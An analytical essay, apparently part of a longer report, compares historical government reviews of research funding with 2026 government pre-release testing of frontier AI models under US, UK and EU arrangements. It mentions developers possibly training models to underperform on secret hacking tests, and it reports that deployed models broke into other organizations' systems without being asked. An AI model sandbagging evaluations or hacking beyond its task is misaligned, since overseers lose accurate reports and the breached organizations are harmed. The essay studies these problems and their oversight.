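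Lam suggests how one person's opinion could carry so much weight. As an official he sat on a board that chose research to fund, and in the same period he served on a jury. Members of both were fair-minded, slow to form a view and grateful to anyone who offered a strong one. He thinks Lighthill's report turned the scientific establishment against AI in the same way, especially the great majority who had not read it. Without the report, he would have expected hesitant and somewhat random decisions. If Lam is right, a verdict has most influence when funders are unsure, and its qualifications matter little because few of those funders read them.

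Other causes also contributed in Edinburgh. Howe, who headed Edinburgh's AI department from 1977 to 1996, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the Council invited Lighthill to review the field because it had heard of the discord among Edinburgh's senior staff. The university had already reorganized them in 1970 without reducing the tension. In 1974 a university committee under Norman Feather recommended keeping AI research but changing its organization. The university then created a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and gave Michie a separate unit. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex, and Bushell thinks his support for Lighthill probably hastened the move.

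By 1979 the new department had only four academic staff. Some of the staff it lost stayed at the university. Howe records that Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin left that year for a theory group in computer science.

The research that survived did not closely match Lighthill's preferences. Robotics, his main example of category B, lost its largest project. But the department continued to work on automated reasoning, where he had said hopes had been disappointed because of the combinatorial explosion. It also built computer-based lessons for schoolchildren, although he had called the more ambitious plans for computers in teaching "singularly untimely and unpromising". His verdict seems to have hurt one expensive line of work and lowered confidence in the rest, but not to have determined which individual projects continued.

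Michie says that the collapse of funding forced trained researchers abroad and that the most gifted tended to go, though he gives no count. Lam had argued that Lighthill's forecast could not have been self-fulfilling, because most AI research took place in other countries. Both can be right. A British cut may not have held back research in America or Japan, as Michie allowed, but it could do great harm to British research, which was the Council's responsibility.

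### The money comes back

Britain's next attempt at a major effort began in September 1982, according to the historical note *Lighthill 1973 Report*. The Council, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a meeting to review work on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", programs that apply stored human expertise to practical problems. The Council accepted the meeting's findings, which became part of a much larger national program.

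In October Roger Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer completed a new review of British AI research, which Agar found among Lighthill's papers. They recommended strengthening Edinburgh, with a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities". Needham had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, but this advice did not require a change of mind. He had warned then against cutting off everything called artificial intelligence, and by 1982 Edinburgh had very little left to cut.

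The money came mainly because of Japan, whose government had announced its Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer. British officials feared for their own industry. Alliance Manchester Business School's *Creating an innovation ecosystem for AI* describes the British response, the Alvey programme, as a £350 million joint effort of industry and universities, which began in 1983. Edinburgh had unwittingly contributed to the alarm. Howe writes that David Warren's version of the programming language Prolog, developed there during the lean years, strongly influenced the Japanese project.

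Edinburgh's department grew from four academic staff to fifteen. Alvey also funded a five-year project there on continuous speech recognition, a subject on which Lighthill thought earlier money had been wasted. The official evaluator, quoted by Lam, estimated that the program added 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI across the country. *Contemporary Cybernetics* (1989) reports the evaluation's finding that probably only one British university department could do research and development in AI when the Japanese announcements came. The evaluation attributed the field's loss of momentum in the early 1970s to "various reasons" and did not single out Lighthill.

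Lighthill's categories outlasted the cut, and Britain restored the money without restoring category B as a subject in its own right. University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) recounts that leading academics, whom Alvey's director called the "artificial intelligentsia", chose the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" partly to avoid association with Lighthill's review. Michie writes that the officials avoided the words "artificial intelligence" altogether and found it easiest to support work that other subjects could justify, such as planning, which resembled operations research. Machine learning was harder to fit in, he says, because it had no similar subject to justify it. Michie had a professional stake in machine learning, but Lam, who disagreed with him about nearly everything else, also observed that knowledge-based systems fitted well into Lighthill's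 category A.

Lighthill never accepted that he had done harm. In 1982 he wrote to the Council's chairman about the reorganization at Edinburgh. Howe's account of 1974 supports what Lighthill wrote, but the department Lighthill described as flourishing had only four academic staff in 1979. In 1986 he told an interviewer that the field had developed "very much as I forecast", and described his aim as "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists. Michie accepted that Lighthill had meant to help British AI and had not intended the wholesale closures.

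### Laser weapons and the human genome

Two American reviews from the late 1980s show other ways verdicts and budgets can be related. A professional society commissioned one and a private foundation paid for the other, so neither is an official review in the strict sense, but both addressed programs that depended on Congress.

In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence against Soviet missiles, and much of the early hope for the resulting Strategic Defense Initiative rested on lasers and particle beams. The American Physical Society asked a group led by Nicolaas Bloembergen and Kumar Patel to assess these weapons, with access to classified information. *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (1987) concluded that several essential components needed to improve at least a hundredfold. Even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to make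 an informed decision on whether such weapons could work.

The initiative's budget nevertheless stayed at roughly $3 billion to $4 billion a year into the early 1990s. The physicists had assessed only beam weapons, and in September 1987 the Pentagon approved plans for a first system that would ram missiles with interceptors. Officials had been leaning toward interceptors before the study came out, so the study probably did not cause the shift. They could also accept its verdict easily, because it called for long research and the initiative was still a research program. Spinardi's account of the later interceptors shows that the same political commitment survived failed tests.

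The genome review came at an earlier stage. In 1986 biologists were arguing about a proposal to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. The Department of Energy supported it, but many biologists feared that a giant project would take money from small laboratories and spend it on tedious work with methods that were far too slow. The National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, chose Bruce Alberts to chair its committee. He had publicly defended small-scale biology against big projects, and other members had also been sceptical.

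In *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), the committee unanimously supported a different project. Laboratories would first map where known markers lay along the chromosomes, study simpler organisms and develop cheaper methods. They would begin sequencing human DNA on a large scale only when the cost had fallen. The committee asked for about $200 million a year for fifteen years, in new money so that existing grants would not be cut. The plan answered the sceptics' main objections, and several sceptics had signed the report.

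Federal funding for genome work began before the committee's report came out in February 1988. The Department of Energy was already spending on the genome, and Congress had given the National Institutes of Health about $17 million for it for fiscal year 1988. The agencies' combined spending rose from about $28 million that year to about $87 million in 1990, when the project officially began, and passed $200 million in 1995. Researchers finished the sequence in 2003. Unlike the fusion planners, the genome committee got roughly the money its timetable required, though more slowly than it had asked. The committee probably influenced what the money bought more than whether Congress provided it. The order of work it proposed gave biologists a project they could support.

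### The state of the art and its prospects

A review can be wrong about what a technology can do now or about what it will do later. These errors affect funding differently, because a buyer mostly needs to know what the technology can do now, while a sponsor of research mostly needs to know what it will do later.

ALPAC was right about the state of the art, though its cost figures had weaknesses. It forecast "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", which held for decades if "useful" means that nobody had to edit the text. But the committee was mistaken about who would want an imperfect translation. Hutchins points out that many readers of Russian science in the 1960s accepted crude, unrevised output because it came quickly, and from the mid-1970s European institutions and exporters had far more to translate than their translators could handle. The committee had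 a stronger case that useful unedited translation was not predictable. The turning point came around 1990, when an IBM group published results from a system that used no grammar rules and relied on statistics from large collections of text.

Lighthill was also mostly right about the AI of his time, apart from his mistake about chess. Lam checked his judgments in 1990 and found that more had held up than had failed. As Lighthill had said, machines could read print but not ordinary handwriting. Machine translation and programs built on expert knowledge had done better than he expected. The computer maker DEC used two of these expert programs to configure its systems, and Lam put their combined size at roughly 20,000 to 30,000 rules. Such programs supported Lighthill's view that success would come in narrow subjects, but they also showed that human knowledge could limit the combinatorial explosion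 more than he had thought.

His larger mistake about prospects concerned category C, where he expected models of nerve cells to benefit psychology more than computing. The work of Longuet-Higgins's group at Edinburgh, as listed by Williams and colleagues, includes a 1969 network that learned to associate pairs of patterns and Geoffrey Hinton's 1977 doctoral thesis on vision. Hinton became one of the founders of modern neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and are loosely inspired by nerve cells. Today's general-purpose AI systems are built from these networks. The general program that Lighthill looked for in category B thus came largely from the exchange between C and A that he wanted to discourage. He was right that no such program would appear within the twenty-five years he considered. But a council that funds basic research is also funding results that take longer,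 and the report did not help it judge those.

Lam's essay shows how easily a careful assessor can repeat this mistake. He found it barely credible that Japanese and British telephone companies were predicting that machines would translate live calls between people speaking different languages, which ordinary phones can now do.

The physicists and the genome committee assessed prospects more accurately, partly because they forecast less. The physicists said what had to improve and how long it would take before anyone could judge the technology. No country has since built a laser defence against long-range missiles. The genome committee tied its timetable to a budget and postponed the most expensive step until the methods were cheaper, so it did not have to know in 1988 which sequencing method would prove best.

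### Why people remember some reviews

Across the programs already described, funders followed reviews less consistently than the ALPAC and Lighthill cases alone would suggest. Those two reviews are famous because a harsh verdict and a fall in funding came close together.

| Review or test | Verdict | What happened to the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALPAC on machine translation, 1966 | No predictable prospect of a useful system | Continued to fall |
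| The Council's computing committee on machine intelligence, 1972 | Give it more support | Fell |
| Lighthill on AI, 1972–73 | Doubtful about basic AI | Fell, then recovered from 1983 |
| ARPA's speech test, 1976 | Harpy met the targets | No successor program |
| Physicists on directed-energy weapons, 1987 | A decade or more of research before anyone could judge | The wider missile defence budget held up |
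| Genome committee, 1988 | Go ahead, mapping first | Rose |
| Stever committee on fusion, 1990 | Increase funding sharply | Fell by 1996 |

Funding moved in the direction of the verdict in three of the seven cases in this table. That proportion means nothing in itself, because the table includes only cases that somebody thought worth writing about and leaves out thousands of routine reviews. But the cases suggest that favourable verdicts are easy to forget when no money follows. Few people outside the history of British computing know that the Council's own committee had backed machine intelligence a few months before the cuts.

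People also forget harsh verdicts that the sponsor later ignores or reverses. Michie gives the example of a British defence committee under Lord Esher. In the early years of aviation, it advised the government to abandon aeroplanes for balloons, and it admitted its mistake the following year. Aeroplanes did so well that hardly anyone remembers the advice.

Researchers who lose funding and officials who cut it both tend to overstate a review's influence. The researchers can blame one report and its author for a decline that had several causes, some within their own programs, such as the quarrels at Edinburgh or the poor output of the early translation systems. Michie was still drafting complaints about Lighthill's qualifications in 1980. Officials can use a review to present their own choice as expert advice.

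A harsh review may still have more effect on average than a favourable one of the same quality, because it is easier to act on. A funder can respond to a harsh review by turning down the next application, which takes no new money and little courage. To act on a favourable review, someone has to take money from something else. The cases here are too few and too oddly chosen to show how large the difference is.

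### Which programs a review decided

Lighthill's report comes closest to having decided a program's fate. The Council's own committee had made a contrary recommendation, yet the main robot project ended within months of the report, before the public had read it. Without the report, the Council might still have cut Edinburgh's funding because of the feud and the cost of computers, but it would probably have spared more basic AI research elsewhere in Britain. The report affected only British work, mostly in category B, for about ten years.

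ALPAC sped up a decline that had begun at least four years earlier and made it last much longer. The report did not stop the Air Force from using machine translation. A milder report in 1966 would probably not have saved most of the projects on Hutchins's list, but a new generation of American projects might have started in the 1970s instead of the 1990s.

The 1982 review by Needham and Swinnerton-Dyer mostly announced a recovery that fear of Japanese competition was already bringing about. The physicists' study of laser weapons neither started nor stopped anything visible in the budget figures. The 1989 cold fusion panel had no federal program to end, and it confirmed a refusal of funding that most of Congress and the department already leaned toward.

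The genome committee did not decide whether the project would exist, but it changed what the project was.

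## What governments ask about frontier AI models, and who sets the question

The committees on machine translation, fusion and the human genome advised governments on whether to pay for research. Governments now also assess finished products that private companies have funded. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, usually want to release them soon after finishing them. The permanent bodies that governments have set up to test these models differ in what they ask and in whether developers must cooperate.

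### The testing bodies in late 2026

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, and whether people could lose control of the models. The government narrowed the question when it changed the name, announcing that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. No law lets the institute compel a company to hand over a model, so it can test only what developers agree to share.

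The American body has had three names. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

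NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's mandate. Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. They are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They also assess foreign models and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The center therefore tests companies' models while acting as the companies' main contact in government. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs from 2024.

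The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ultimately order a company to withdraw it from the European market. The Act set these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026. European officials ask mainly whether a developer has met its duties, so the developer has to produce much of the evidence.

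In November 2024 several of these bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to compare methods and run joint tests. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name replaces "safety", the reason for testing, with "measurement", the work its members share.

| Body | What it mainly asks | Whether it can compel a developer |
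| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Could this model enable serious harm or escape control? | No |
| US center (CAISSI) | Does this model pose a demonstrable risk to national security? | No |
| EU AI Office | Has the developer met its legal duties? | Yes, through the Commission |
| International network | How should governments measure these models? | No |

### How Executive Order 14409 works

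In the United States, the center no longer sets the question that matters most for a model's release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3 of the order gave three parts of the government 60 days to create a process for judging models before release: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.

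These agencies were to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how well a model must do on it to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the White House, CISA and others.

They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

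Under the executive order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though many reports say they come before public release. A model may therefore reach the public much later than 30 days after the government first sees it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

Lastly, the order rules out reading this section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

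The order settles less of the framing than its detail suggests.

| Choice | What the order settles | What outsiders do not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Whether the model has advanced cyber capabilities | Which capabilities count |
| Baseline | Nothing | Whether officials compare the model with human hackers, existing tools or earlier models |
| Time horizon | Nothing (the 30 days limit the government's access) | Whether officials consider what users could make the model do months later |
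| Standard of proof | Nothing | How strong the evidence must be, and who loses if it is unclear |
| Pass mark | A threshold will exist | Where it lies |

The wording also leaves some doubt about who sets the pass mark. The three agencies develop the benchmark and determine the threshold, but the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes this to mean that the director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check for errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on the developers for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would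 be better protected from a developer's influence than from the department's.

The center has only a small part in this arrangement. The agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director, but the center's mandate covers unclassified work. It is also weak. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired and dismissed one director within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months.

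Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders would have trouble finding out, as with the Science Research Council's private guidance to Lighthill.

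They would have more trouble now than a year ago, because the center has stopped publishing its assessments. Within days of the order, the administration reportedly told it to stop, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). NIST's site still lists one assessment from around that time, of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

### The summer of 2026

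The administration intervened in two releases before its framework existed. The first involved Anthropic, which had announced in April that its Mythos model had exceptional cybersecurity abilities. That announcement set off the process that led to the order, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to the company's Mythos 5 model and to Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but American customers lost access to it too. The models came back after 19 days, according to De Mooy.

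On 26 June OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model only as a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and said the government had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change bad news and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" on 8 July for a broad launch. The model came out the next day. Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that month.

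An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to go through it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

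*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan 2026) describes a coalition of left and right that asked for the framework to be published, and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. The group Protect Democracy sued under the freedom of information law and received 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus 2026), published in September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with other governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain's institute, which depends on American companies for most of the leading models it tests.

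### Voluntary review or licensing

Critics charge that the United States now has a licensing system that the government calls voluntary. The order forbids such a system, so their argument depends on what a developer could reasonably infer from the events of June. The Commerce Department had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, which gave OpenAI good reason to doubt that it could freely refuse a government request. OpenAI's announcement and the reported government approval are good evidence that officials decided when the public could have GPT-5.6. They do not show that OpenAI feared a penalty, since it might have agreed simply to keep good relations with the government.

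The charge comes from more than one political camp. Conner wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the later analysis, so they count as one opinion. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that usually favours less regulation, calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Another critic, in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, calls it arbitrary and suspects that officials were punishing Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the administration over military use of its models. The public record neither confirms nor refutes that suspicion. Conner also warns that such a system would let a president favour one company or deny a rival political party early access.

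Several of the same critics accept the basic idea and object mainly to unwritten rules. Transformer notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and De Mooy calls security review before release reasonable in principle.

The White House has defended the order as a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security, but it has not explained why the framework must be secret. One possible reason is that a published set of hacking tests would show foreign intelligence services which attacks worry the NSA and which ones it has not thought of. Another is that developers could train a model to do badly on those tests while leaving its other hacking abilities intact.

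One reason for a fast review is that models that find software flaws help defenders as well as attackers, and a slow review delays repairs at the hospitals, banks and utilities that the order is meant to protect. Congress would also probably have taken far longer than 60 days to write a licensing law, and Anthropic's model already existed.

These arguments support keeping the tests secret much more than they support hiding the rules around them. In DARPA's speech tests of the 1980s, laboratories knew the vocabulary and the scoring but not the recordings. De Mooy gives a closer precedent in American export rules, which for decades have listed the length of encryption key that brings a product under control, while the government's methods of assessing encryption have stayed classified. A company could therefore work out its obligations without learning any secrets.

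A public threshold has a drawback too, because developers can build to just below it. European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and an earlier American threshold was 10²⁶. A developer can predict this number before training begins. But better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computing, and a little further training can add a dangerous skill without bringing the total near the limit. A cyber benchmark measures the danger more directly than a count of operations does, and its result is harder for a developer to predict. De Mooy would use the public number to decide which models receive a closer examination. Developers would then know whether to expect a review without knowing what the tests contain.

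Her remaining questions are about what happens after a test. Nobody outside knows what starts the 30-day period, what could extend it or what happens when it ends. Roughly 100 organizations have early access, but there are no published criteria for joining them. She wants every review to end in one of a short list of outcomes, with written reasons, a right of appeal, and release by default if the time expires. Airey Neave, the MP who challenged Britain's fusion cuts in 1968, had only a minister's summary to work from. A developer whose model the NSA has labelled may know more than he did, but its customers and smaller competitors probably know less.

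Congress has only begun to deal with this. In June a House committee advanced Republican Jay Obernolte's bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Another proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits and security testing. Conner points to the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as first attempts to define when a government may restrict a model. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

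### How this differs from a funding review

ALPAC's members took two and a half years to judge a field and had to guess what it might produce, whereas an assessor with 30 days can test a working model. Lighthill gave himself only two months, but he worked out his categories as he went along. Thirty days can be enough only if officials have chosen the question, the tests and the pass mark beforehand. The American order meets this condition on paper, since the threshold should exist before a model arrives. The interventions in June did not meet it, because the agencies still had weeks left to finish the benchmark.

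Assessors still have to forecast even when they have the finished model. Just Security contrasts a model with a drug, which scientists can test as a fixed compound with a known formula. A model's behaviour changes with further training, users' instructions and the other systems it is connected to. Assessors therefore test one version of a model that customers will go on changing.

Governments also have less power over frontier developers than they had over the researchers ALPAC reviewed. The agencies that commissioned ALPAC funded the research, so a researcher who refused to cooperate risked losing the next grant. A frontier developer funds its own work, chooses when to offer a model, often knows more about that model than the government does, and can decline unless a law or a threat makes it agree. An institute that depends on goodwill has some reason to avoid verdicts that would make companies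 stop sharing. Britain's larger budget gives its institute something to offer in return, since good testers can find problems the developer missed. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to increase the center's funding, which suggests that at least one company values competent testing.

The largest difference is in which mistake does more harm.

| Mistaken verdict | In a review of research funding | In an assessment before release |
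| --- | --- | --- |
| "Not capable", when the technology is | The government stops research that would have paid off | The company releases a dangerous model |
| "Capable", when it is not | The government goes on paying for research that leads nowhere | The government delays a harmless and useful model |

British research suffered after Lighthill doubted what general-purpose programs could do, but a testing institute's doubts about a model's abilities today would not stop the model from going on sale.

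This changes how much a negative test should count. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, *H* the harm to expect if it has the ability and the company releases it, and *D* the cost of holding it back. Holding it back is worthwhile if

*p* > *D* / *H*

Suppose also that a test would find the ability, if it is there, with probability *q*, and never reports one that isn't there. If the testers find nothing, the probability falls to

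*p*′ = *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model with the ability would cause $10 billion in harm and delaying a model would cost $500 million. Officials should then hold back any model with more than a 5 percent chance of having the ability. They start with a probability of 30 percent. If a test that would detect the ability half the time finds nothing, the probability falls to about 18 percent, and they should keep holding the model back. If the test would detect it nine times in ten, the probability falls to about 4 percent, and they should allow the release. Both tests found nothing, so an institute that reports only that result, without estimating how likely its test was to detect the ability, leaves out information officials need to decide.

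Nobody can estimate *H* with any confidence, and *q* is hard to measure because it depends on how much effort testers put in. But whatever their values, a weak test that finds nothing unfairly harms the researchers in a funding review and unfairly benefits the developer in an assessment before release.

Michie spent years attacking Lighthill's report, and the cold fusion researchers eventually obtained a second review. They knew enough to find a panel's errors and had good reason to publicize them. A developer whose dangerous model has passed a weak test also knows enough to find the errors, but has much less reason to publicize them. The people the model would harm cannot see the test. Independent critics therefore matter more than they did in 1973, and a secret framework makes their work much harder.

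Developers also have reasons to acknowledge their models' dangers. Anthropic itself announced Mythos's hacking abilities. A company may want to warn people or advertise its progress, and a disaster caused by a model it released would hurt the company.

Wrongly holding back a model also does harm. During Anthropic's 19-day shutdown, hospitals, banks and universities that had built on its models learned that a government decision could switch off a supplier without warning. The government can undo that mistake fairly easily by lifting the restriction. How easily it can undo the mistake of wrongly allowing a release depends on how the company released the model. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls and could withdraw them quickly. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and keep the numbers that make it work, and the government cannot recall those copies.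 The case for caution before release is therefore much stronger for open-weight models, whose American developers were largely absent from the preview of the framework.

The easiest course for officials has reversed as well. Funders could act on a harsh review of research by rejecting the next application. To act on a harsh review of a model, officials must confront a large company, find a legal power to use and answer the company's customers, whereas a lenient review requires no action. De Mooy's proposal to release models by default when the review period ends would strengthen this imbalance. It would also stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely without giving a reason, so the choice depends partly on whether one fears careless reviewers or arbitrary ones more.

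### What a cyber-only question leaves out

The NSA's narrow question, whether a model is good enough at hacking to need special handling, has the advantage of leading directly to a decision, unlike the question Lighthill answered. The agency's staff also know the subject. Hacking is easier to test than most dangers because a program either breaks into a test network or fails to. It also made sense to start with hacking because a model with unusual cyber abilities prompted the order.

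But a model can be dangerous in ways that a hacking test would miss. The center's mandate lets it evaluate models for biological and chemical weapons risks, but under the order, its findings on those risks lead to neither a label nor early access. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies ask about such dangers informally or whether the secret framework goes further than the order.

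The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, as Conner summarizes it, divides the risks of frontier models into misuse by people, malfunctions such as loss of control, and effects on society, such as mass unemployment. A cyber benchmark covers one part of misuse. Its limits showed over the summer, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems. A test of capability, which is all the order covers, could have warned that these models were able to do this, but could not have predicted that they would do it without being asked to break in.

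The order also treats models one at a time. De Mooy argues that dangerous abilities increasingly come from several AI agents working together, sharing information and using outside tools. Two models that each fall short of the threshold might exceed it together. An assessor would then need to examine the combination and whoever assembled it, but the order is addressed only to model developers.

Foreign developers are outside the arrangement in practice. A Chinese company is unlikely to offer the NSA a month of early access to its next model, so American officials will usually see it when everyone else does. The center can assess the model after release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then it can only identify risks to which people are already exposed.

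People may also misread a narrow verdict. De Mooy notes that developers could advertise that their models had completed the government's 30-day review. A customer could easily take this to mean that a model is safe, when the NSA had asked only about hacking. Headlines left out the cold fusion panel's distinction between special funding and ordinary grants, even though that panel published its whole report. The NSA could reduce the risk by stating publicly, with each completed review, which dangers it had not examined.

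The German government faces the same choice of scope for the institute it is planning. According to LawAI, Germany's National Security Council seems to have had mainly cybersecurity in mind. The first staff are to cover both security and safety, drawing on the federal information security office and the agency that regulates telecommunications. A senior official has since indicated that the government intends to build something broader.

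## Comparisons, test effort and realism in frontier model tests

After an agency decides to test a model's hacking ability, it must still choose which test to use, what to compare the score with, and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and any of these choices can change its verdict.

### What the official guidance asks of testers

Two official documents from 2026 give advice on these choices. In January the American center, then still called CAISI, released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary advice on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. The international network of testing bodies built on the draft and finished its own guidance in July, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*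 (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Under *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, testers first write down why they are testing. They then define the construct, the ability they mean to measure, and say what it leaves out. Next they check construct validity, meaning whether the test measures that ability. For example, a multiple-choice quiz about computer security measures knowledge of hacking better than the ability to hack.

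The test also has to be hard enough to separate the best models. Testers call a benchmark saturated when these models all score too high to tell apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's model of that name scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit software flaws. But the model scored only 39.0 percent on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch by the company noze.

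The score may have dropped because the newer flaws are harder, or because the older ones appeared in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Either way, the lower score is the better guide to what the model could do with software released next month.

Evaluators usually guard against contamination by keeping the questions secret. In July, NIST began a program that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The agency, then called the National Bureau of Standards, did the same for DARPA's speech tests in the 1980s.

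The network's guidance covers only ready-made tests that a computer scores. It leaves out tests of a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves most of the special problems of testing AI agents, which act over many steps, to other documents. An official deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release would want all these kinds of evidence.

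### Four baselines for one model

ALPAC's verdict on machine translation depended partly on which human translators it used for comparison. A tester who finds that a frontier model solves, say, 25 of 100 hacking tasks has more baselines to choose from than ALPAC had.

| Baseline | Tasks solved | What the model's 25 seems to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 60 | The model cannot replace a specialist |
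| Novices with only a search engine | 5 | The model could make many more people dangerous |
| The last model the public could use | 22 | Releasing this model adds little |
| The best model from a rival country | 15 | The home industry is ahead |

All four conclusions could be true at once, so an institute that reports only one has chosen the impression its readers will get.

AISI has used human experience to grade the difficulty of its cyber tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over a tenth of the time in early 2024, and were rapidly passing expert baselines. An expert baseline is easy to understand, but it stops being informative once models pass it, and it is of little use for judging misuse because most people who might misuse a model are not experts.

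The novice baseline fits misuse better. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model and another with ordinary tools such as an internet search. The difference between the groups' results is the model's contribution. These studies take time and many volunteers, but they measure something different from tests of the model alone, even when the model does well in those tests. A model that fails alone may still help a person past the one step that person could not manage.

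Comparing a model with an earlier one is easy and shows progress well, but the size of the gap depends on how hard the tasks are. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On short tasks simulating attacks on networks, the newer model averaged 100 percent and the older one 94 percent. On finding and exploiting flaws, the scores were 100 and 85 percent, and on avoiding detection they were 52 and 51 percent. The gap was much larger on a long and difficult test that AISI reported in December, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

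The previous model is also a dangerous baseline for deciding whether to release a new one. If each model completes only three more tasks than the last, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases add up to thirty more tasks. A fixed baseline, such as what novices could do before any of these models existed, would show the whole increase.

### Comparing rival countries' models

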